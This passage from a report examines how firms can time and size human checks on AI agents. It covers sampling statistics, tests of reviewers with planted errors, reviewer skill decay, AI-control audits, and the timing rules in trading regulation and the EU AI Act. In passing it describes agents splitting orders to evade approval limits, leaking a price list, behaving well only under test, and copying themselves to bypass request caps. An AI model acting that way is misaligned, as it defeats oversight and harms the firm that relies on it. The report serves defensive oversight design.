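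If the firm samples risky actions more heavily, it learns less about the others. With a plain random sample, the bound after a month in which no harmful actions are found is 71 harmful actions a day in each group. With the heavier sampling of risky actions, the bound falls to about five in the risky group but rises to 270 in the rest. If people sampled only risky actions, they would find the first harmful one even sooner, but they would never discover a fault anywhere else.

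The firm also has to weight what people find. Each sampled action stands for all the similar actions that nobody looked at:

estimated harmful actions = sum over groups of (finds × actions passed ÷ actions sampled) ÷ share that people recognise

Suppose people find ten harmful actions in an unusually bad month:

| Group (illustrative firm) | Passed per day | Sampled per day | Actions each sample stands for | Finds in 30 days | Estimate for 30 days |
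|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 150 | 33 | 9 | 300 |
| Other | 94,500 | 50 | 1,890 | 1 | 1,890 |

The total of 2,190 comes to 73 a day. Dividing by 0.7, to account for harmful actions that people saw but didn't recognise, raises this to about 104. If the firm forgot the weights and treated the 6,000 samples as a plain random sample, it would get 166 a day before that correction, more than twice the 73. Auditors following the PCAOB standard likewise project the errors in each group separately and add the results.

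The weighted estimate still depends heavily on one find, which accounts for 1,890 of the 2,190. Before the correction, the estimate would be 10 a day without that find and 136 a day with a second one like it. A firm should report the number of finds in each group along with the total.

### Sampling whole tasks

Some harm is visible only across several actions, such as when an agent splits a large order to stay under an approval limit. People can find it by sampling whole goals or subgoals, but the number they can cover depends on their review method.

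If a reviewer can judge a subgoal as quickly as a single action, by comparing its result with its stated aim, 200 samples a day cover a tenth of the firm's 2,000 daily subgoals. Finding the first bad action then takes about two weeks on average. Reviewers may recognise fewer bad actions this way, because one is easy to overlook among the 50 actions in a subgoal. Even if they recognise 20% of them, finding the first takes only 50 days on average.

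If the reviewer has to read every action in a subgoal, reading 200 actions covers only four subgoals. Suppose a fault ruins every action in 1% of the subgoals. A random sample of 200 actions has an 87% chance of including at least one bad action, while a sample of four whole subgoals has a 4% chance. Actions in the same subgoal tend to share faults, so the reviewer learns little about the rest of the firm's work by reading more of them.

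Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so the quick method's large apparent advantage may not hold in practice. For example, all three quotes may be in the inbox even though the agent leaked the firm's price list to get them. The firm could judge most of its sampled subgoals by their results and read a few in full.

One clean run doesn't prove that an agent can do a task safely either. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same office tasks. In one task involving a change request, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs, so someone watching a single run would have had a one-in-eight chance of seeing it. Several other tasks had no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for their damage rate still reached 36.9%.

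### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The PCAOB standard recognises that auditors may examine a misstatement and fail to recognise it, which would make a procedure ineffective even if they examined every item. It says that good planning and supervision can reduce this risk to a negligible level. That seems optimistic for reviewers of AI agents. If the firm's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the first find would take ten years on average. A month without finds would be consistent with as many as about 366 harmful actions a day, instead of 71.

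The firm can measure its reviewers' recognition rate by planting known errors among the actions they sample. Reviewers check actions after the fact, so the firm can add a false record to the queue without any agent carrying out the action. If it planted two errors a day, it would have 100 results after 50 days. If reviewers caught 70 of them, the true recognition rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. The firm has to leave the planted errors out of its estimate of real harm.

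Gan and Gan (2026) add in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a test of human reviewers with planted errors should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to catch every error. Like tests of automated reviewers, such a test measures detection of only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

A test like this could still overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. Two planted errors a day make up about 1% of what they see, while a real missed action would appear in the sample only about once every 500 days, and people may pay more attention when they expect to find something. This is a reason to plant errors permanently instead of running one test a year, because the firm then gets the extra attention as well as the measurement.

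### Widening the sample after a find

Finding a harmful action in the sample reveals a fault and also raises the upper bound. If reviewers find one in 6,000 samples, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, and the firm's bound rises from 71 to 112 harmful actions a day. If they find two, it rises to about 149.

A larger random sample does little to help find a rare fault. Doubling the firm's sample to 400 would raise its chance of finding the next harmful action only from 0.14% to 0.28%. The firm should first look for actions that resemble the harmful one it found. For instance, if an agent ordered at an outdated price, ordinary software can search the log for every order that used the same price list. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should also ask what caused each error, and consider wider implications when they find fraud than when they find an honest mistake.

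Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) automate the widening in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. Each decision comes with a confidence score. People review every decision below a threshold and spot-check the others with a fixed probability, correcting any errors before the decision becomes final. When they find an error in a spot check, the threshold rises and they review more decisions. When they find an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. Each error counts as 1 divided by the probability that someone would review it, the same weighting the firm needs for its risky actions.

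Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review approaches a chosen target over time, even if the confidence scores are poor. But this guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If the firm spot-checked 200 of every 99,500 actions and its agents made ten errors a day, the guarantee would set no limit on that share after a month. After a year, it would still allow the share to miss the target by at least nearly 14 percentage points. In their two safety tests, 21% and 30% of the AI responses were unsafe, compared with one harmful action in 10,000 at the firm. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right.

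### How auditors lose their skill

Even if a test confirms that reviewers recognise 70% of harmful actions, they may not stay that good. Gan and Gan model a reviewer who draws on three sources of evidence: what an untrained person could see, the reviewer's own skill and an automated checker. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good items, the model gives

detection rate = Φ(√(baseline + skill + checker) − 1.645)

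where Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. Part of the skill disappears in each period, and practice and training replace some of it. The organisation decides how much of each to pay for by weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors.

Once the checker is good, the detection rate is already close to 100%, so extra skill adds little to it. An organisation that keeps its total costs as low as possible therefore cuts back on practice and training. In the simulation it does so knowingly, although it bears the full cost of every missed error:

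| Quality of the checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration, so the figures aren't forecasts. They also assume that the people and the checker supply independent evidence, that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that errors are no more common at those times. If people and software tend to miss the same errors, the sum in the formula overstates what they can detect together. An organisation may also have reason to keep more skill if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable.

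The closest real evidence is a study of hospitals that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

Gan and Gan apply their model to *AI control*, a set of methods for using AI models safely even if the models work against their users. In some of these methods, a monitor picks a limited number of outputs for people to audit, and the designers assume that an audit always exposes an attack. If the auditors become less skilled, these methods give less protection, even if the monitor and the audit budget stay the same.

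The same could happen at the illustrative firm. Suppose its reviewers' recognition rate falls from 70% to 40% while they continue to sample 200 actions a day. The average wait for the first find grows from nearly two years to 3.4, and a month with no finds is consistent with up to 124 harmful actions a day instead of 71. Anyone who looked only at the number of samples and finds would miss the problem, because worse reviewers report fewer faults.

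The model doesn't fit these reviewers perfectly because they practise every day, but nearly everything they see is harmless, and nobody tells them when they miss something. Planted errors with quick feedback would give them practice at catching problems. Ordinary samples are useful too, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns, reviewers who handle only rare anomalies may forget what normal behaviour looks like.

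Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear reactor operators in the United States. To keep an active licence, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return, and all operators take an annual operating test. Reviewers would similarly do a minimum amount of checking without software, take regular tests, and work under supervision if they fell behind. The minimum should take into account how many errors reviewers need to detect, as well as hours.

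Small tests won't reveal a gradual decline. With 100 bad and 100 good cases, the typical error in measuring a reviewer's skill is about twice the skill that Gan and Gan's simulated reviewers would lose in one period without practice. To detect a gradual decline, the firm would have to combine results from several people or compare tests taken further apart in time.

It also has to start training reviewers before a crisis. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and training takes four months to have an effect, they need to start 37% above the minimum to stay above it until the training works.

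### Whether sampling deters

People may behave better when they know that someone could check their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less blindly on automation. The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The proposal assumes that the prospect of an audit will make researchers learn more about what their AI systems produce, which seems plausible but is a prediction.

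A low chance of getting caught also weakens deterrence. At the illustrative firm, sampling would have a 0.14% chance of discovering a harmful action. If a person gained $1,000 from the action and could keep it even if caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $710,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

There is much less reason to expect random checks to deter AI agents. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and it may not know that sampling takes place. Its training might have made it avoid actions that people are likely to catch, but there seems to be little evidence on whether a small chance of a later check changes agents' behavior. Gibbs and colleagues assume for one of their results that auditing can only reduce later errors, because the system learns from the feedback. This assumption is about learning rather than deterrence, and one find every two years would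 give the firm's agents very little to learn from.

An agent that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* raises this as a caution for designers, not as a measured result. Random sampling helps here because the firm can choose which actions to examine after the agent has taken them, so the agent can't tell in advance which ones will be examined.

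The firm can still use deterrence on the people who run the agents. Suppose 20 managers each authorise ten goals a day. Each day, the firm picks one of the 200 goals at random and asks the manager who authorised it to explain what the agents did. Each manager would face a review about once every 20 days, often enough to have a reason to pay attention.

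## What trading rules and AI law require about timing

The illustrative firm has so far chosen the timing of all its checks. A firm that trades shares by computer has less freedom, because regulators in the United States and the European Union require some checks at machine speed. AI law mostly does not specify when checks must happen.

### Checks on every order

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied since 2011 to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. A broker's systems must check each order before sending it and reject it if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker chooses the limits and ranges. The credit and capital limits apply to running totals, so a trader can't get round them by splitting a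 large order.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself and can't leave them to a customer's software. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately after execution. At least once a year, the broker must review how well the whole system works, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, is more detailed about timing:

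| When | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Before each order | Software blocks orders outside set limits on price, value and volume |
| After a set number of repeated executions | The trading system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Within five seconds of an event | An alert tells staff about unexpected trading |
| Immediately, in an emergency | The firm can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders |
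| By the next trading day | A surveillance system raises alerts about possible market manipulation |
| Before a material change to the system | A person chosen by senior management reviews the change |
| Every year | The firm assesses its own systems and controls, and tests them at twice the peak volume of the past six months |

The limit on repeated executions, like the illustrative firm's cap of 100 actions between checks, doesn't become looser when the algorithm speeds up. The firm could adopt a similar rule for purchasing, under which an agent that orders the same item 20 times in a day must stop until a named employee has looked at the orders.

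The five-second limit covers only the alert. Staff must then act as soon as possible, but the regulation sets no deadline for stopping the system. The illustrative firm's agents take about six actions in five seconds, whereas Knight Capital's router made about 7,400 trades in the same time. A time limit therefore controls exposure only if the firm also knows how fast its system acts.

The assessment can be yearly because it examines the controls, not the individual orders. But a control that fails silently could go unnoticed until the next assessment. If the illustrative firm's automated reviewer, which catches nine harmful actions a day, stopped working the day after a yearly assessment, nearly 3,300 harmful actions that it would have caught would get through before the next assessment. If the firm tested the reviewer every day with a harmless action that it should block, the firm would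 discover the failure within a day.

### Halting a whole market

American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, unless this happens in the last 35 minutes of trading. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI development, points out that exchanges wrote such rules "when everyone was calm", so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading.

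Even a very short pause may help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. US regulators reported that when trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

In March 2020, the 7% fall triggered a halt on four days out of eight. On two of those four days, the index still closed more than 9% down. A working group from the exchanges and other market firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though its members were judging a system they ran themselves.

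China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a system that paused trading at a 5% move and closed the market at 7%. Prices passed both thresholds on two of the system's first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them. None of these episodes shows what would have happened without a halt, but the Chinese case suggests that a badly placed threshold can help cause one.

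### How well a firm's own controls work

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created a $444 billion order. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

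The automatic blocks surely prevented a far larger sale, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended. The firm had no block that would have rejected the whole order. A pop-up warned the trader, who could dismiss it without reading all the warnings. The regulator also found that the firm took too long to escalate its internal alerts. The parts of the system that relied on a person's attention were the weakest, much as with permission prompts for AI agents.

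A control can be legally required and still not work. The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital's trading limit turned out not to be connected to anything. Cases like this show how controls fail but not how often, because the news rarely reports controls that work.

### Where trading differs from other work

Ordinary software can compare a share order's price, quantity and account with a limit, as it can with the illustrative firm's payments. An e-mail to a supplier has no such figures, so a person or an AI model has to read it.

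Share orders also pass through a limited number of exchanges, each of which can refuse them, but AI agents have no comparable gateway. An agent might use an e-mail service, a bank and a supplier's website in the same minute, and nobody can halt its activity on all three at once except by stopping the agent. The firm's harness is therefore the best place for an emergency stop.

A market halt also has an obvious trigger, because a single index measures the danger. An agent that is misusing customer data may look normal in every figure the firm tracks. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that emergency switches for agents can work automatically only if someone can specify the triggering events in advance. Agents in unfamiliar situations often run into problems that nobody specified.

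Even in trading, an emergency stop can cancel unexecuted orders, but a completed trade normally stands. During the illustrative firm's four-hour delay, a payment is much like an unexecuted order, because the firm can still withdraw it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it sets no interval for checks. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

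*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, stresses that a person must be able to override the system, not merely be present. It also cites draft European Commission guidelines under which a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who can't in fact overturn its output.

This standard affects timing even though it contains no number. If an action takes effect before anyone can read it and nobody can reverse it, no person could have overridden it. For such actions, the article arguably requires a blocking check or a hold, however quickly staff respond to alerts.

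The law requires less of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers must specify. A provider could write "review a sample every hour" into its instructions, but it is uncertain how firmly this would bind the deployer.

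Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after sale, in proportion to the risks, but sets no fixed interval for doing so. Article 73 normally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authorities, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines don't cover stopping the system, and the illustrative firm's agents would take 1.5 million actions in 15 days.

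The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Even then, they will not apply to many business agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover the illustrative firm's purchasing agents.

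Technical standards may eventually make the duties more specific, but they may not set an interval between checks. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the accuracy standard describes ways to measure accuracy without setting a minimum level. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. A firm that wants a specific interval has to work it out and be ready to defend it.

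### Data protection, yearly audits and negligence

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. In general, the person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

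A decision doesn't count as fully automated if a person is meaningfully involved. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, that involvement can't be a token gesture, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The rule applies to each qualifying decision, so reviewing a sample doesn't satisfy it for the rest. Suppose the illustrative firm used an agent to reject 500 job applicants a day, and one recruiter carefully reviewed 180 of those rejections. The other 320 would still be fully automated.

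From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies to the companies that build the most powerful models, so it doesn't cover a firm that uses an agent to buy supplies.

| Provision | Interval, trigger or standard | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Trigger and interval | Checks before each order, yearly review |
| EU algorithmic trading regulation | Trigger and interval | Checks before each order, alerts within five seconds, yearly self-assessment |
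| AI Act, Article 14 | Standard | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Standard | Monitoring throughout the system's life |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Trigger | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days of learning of an incident |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Trigger and standard | Safeguards for each significant automated decision, and human involvement that is meaningful |
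| Illinois audits | Interval | Once a year from 2028 |

A firm could be liable for checking too rarely even if no law says how often to check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, and that a responsible director therefore couldn't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. The paper relies mainly on established cases about negligence and directors' duties, and courts haven't settled how these apply to agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may give some indication because it alleges that the company lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring.

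### Reviews by calendar or by event

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of timing an outside review of whether an AI developer is following its own safety policy. The developer could commission the review whenever convenient, at regular intervals, or after events such as a planned model release or a major incident.

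| Timing | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| When convenient | Fits the staff's workload | Long gaps are possible, and the developer can choose a flattering moment |
| By calendar | Outsiders know when to expect a review | It may come too rarely for a fast-changing system, and staff may behave better just before it |
| By event | Comes when the risk is high | Problems can grow while nothing triggers a review, and developers may resist delaying a release |

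Improved behaviour before a review is a weakness of calendar-based reviews, but it can be a benefit of event-based ones, because staff who are especially careful just before a model's release are careful when it matters. Homewood and colleagues nevertheless suggest a review every 12 months in both of their more demanding options. They worry that event-based reviews would become burdensome for a company with many models, and they think the benefit of more frequent reviews may not justify the cost.

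That may be reasonable for a developer's policies, but it would be a poor schedule for checking the work of agents, which take 36.5 million actions a year at the illustrative firm. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish between following a policy and having one that is good enough. A firm that promises to check its agents every quarter and does so passes a compliance review, even if its agents need a check every minute.

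The EU AI Act treats a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system as a reason to assess it again. Nannini and colleagues point out that it's hard to say when an agent's adaptation during use becomes such a modification. If its behaviour drifts a little each day, the change is easy to miss because no single day stands out. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

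The illustrative firm could use both kinds of trigger, reviewing its controls before every new model, tool or permission, after every serious incident, and at least once every five million actions. The last rule would mean a review every 50 days at the agents' current volume, or every 25 days if that volume doubled.

### Defined intervention points

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It instead recommends "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", based on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility.

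The companion report cites Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which lists four kinds of trigger for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. None depends on a fixed schedule. These triggers resemble the illustrative firm's blocking checks on payments, deletions and access rights. Neither the report nor the framework is law, and the firm still has to decide what counts as unusual.

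The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible in principle, but one reviewer at the illustrative firm would need about 167 working days to gather the evidence. The firm should also tighten its checks again after the agent is updated, because the evidence covers only the old version.

### Doubts about oversight at machine speed

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work as written for agents. It assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for that, especially when several work together. A firm can't always return to an earlier safe state after an irreversible action. Effective oversight could also cost so much that there would be no reason to use an agent.

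This analysis is legal rather than empirical, and it is most convincing when applied to a person watching actions as they happen. In trading, a person can exercise some control in advance by setting limits that software enforces on every order. But this works only for dangers that someone can express as a limit.

Blycha and colleagues want to extend the same approach to agents generally. People would write an agent's legal authority into machine-readable instruments, and software would check each action against them before it takes effect. The software could allow, refuse or forward the action, or send it to a responsible person. That person would only need to review cases that the instruments don't settle.

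Because this last channel can become overloaded, they propose a cap on how many cases it carries. If cases exceed the cap, the software narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. The cap covers all the agents in a group, so an agent can't make more requests by copying itself. With one reviewer and 20 agents, the illustrative firm might allow 180 requests a day in total. An agent that reached the cap would lose permissions instead of joining a queue.

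Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and the simulations meant to measure its effect are still to come. They acknowledge that the design can't ensure a person considers each request carefully. But the cap does prevent the worst outcome of an overloaded channel, in which tired reviewers approve everything to keep the work moving.

### Should the law set fixed intervals?

A fixed interval is easy to enforce because an inspector can quickly check whether a yearly review took place. Judging whether oversight was effective takes expertise, and even experts may disagree for months. Regulators have few experts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom work on enforcing the AI Act.

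A legally required interval between checks also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so the checks can catch gradual drift and controls that have stopped working unnoticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that a company that binds itself to wait for safety reviews will fall behind rivals that don't. A legal minimum would partly prevent this because it applies to every competitor.

The main objection to setting a calendar interval in law is that it becomes looser as systems speed up, because they make more decisions between checks. A single interval would also be too strict for agents that draft orders and too lax for agents that grant access to systems. Firms might treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. Lawmakers would have to keep revising the interval, and the delays to the AI Act suggest that they can't be relied on to do so quickly.

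Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for AI developers that sets no fixed interval. Developers would publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. They would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *review debt* for when a company moves on to a new system before properly assessing serious problems in the previous one.

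The same debt can build up at a firm that buys its agents. Suppose the illustrative firm gets a new version every 30 days and needs 45 days to review one. After a year it has received 12 versions and finished reviewing eight. The firm would satisfy a law that required a yearly review, but not a rule against using unreviewed versions. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that a quick review can be excellent and a long one inadequate, so the times are a warning sign, not a measure of safety. They also expect companies to manipulate the figures and want an outside supervisor to keep the records.

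On balance, the law should set maximum times or numbers of actions only where the danger is specific, and otherwise require firms to set and justify their own. The EU's trading regulation comes fairly close to this. It requires alerts within five seconds, where a common figure is practical, and lets each firm choose how many repeated executions its system may make. But a firm can choose far too high a number, so a regulator would need to see the number and the reasoning behind it, and test whether the system stops there.

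Fixed intervals are most useful when agents stop by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving each agent a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. If the illustrative firm's 20 agents expired every month, their owners would consider 240 renewals a year. This would take about 30 working days at an hour per renewal, and a forgotten agent would run for a month at most.
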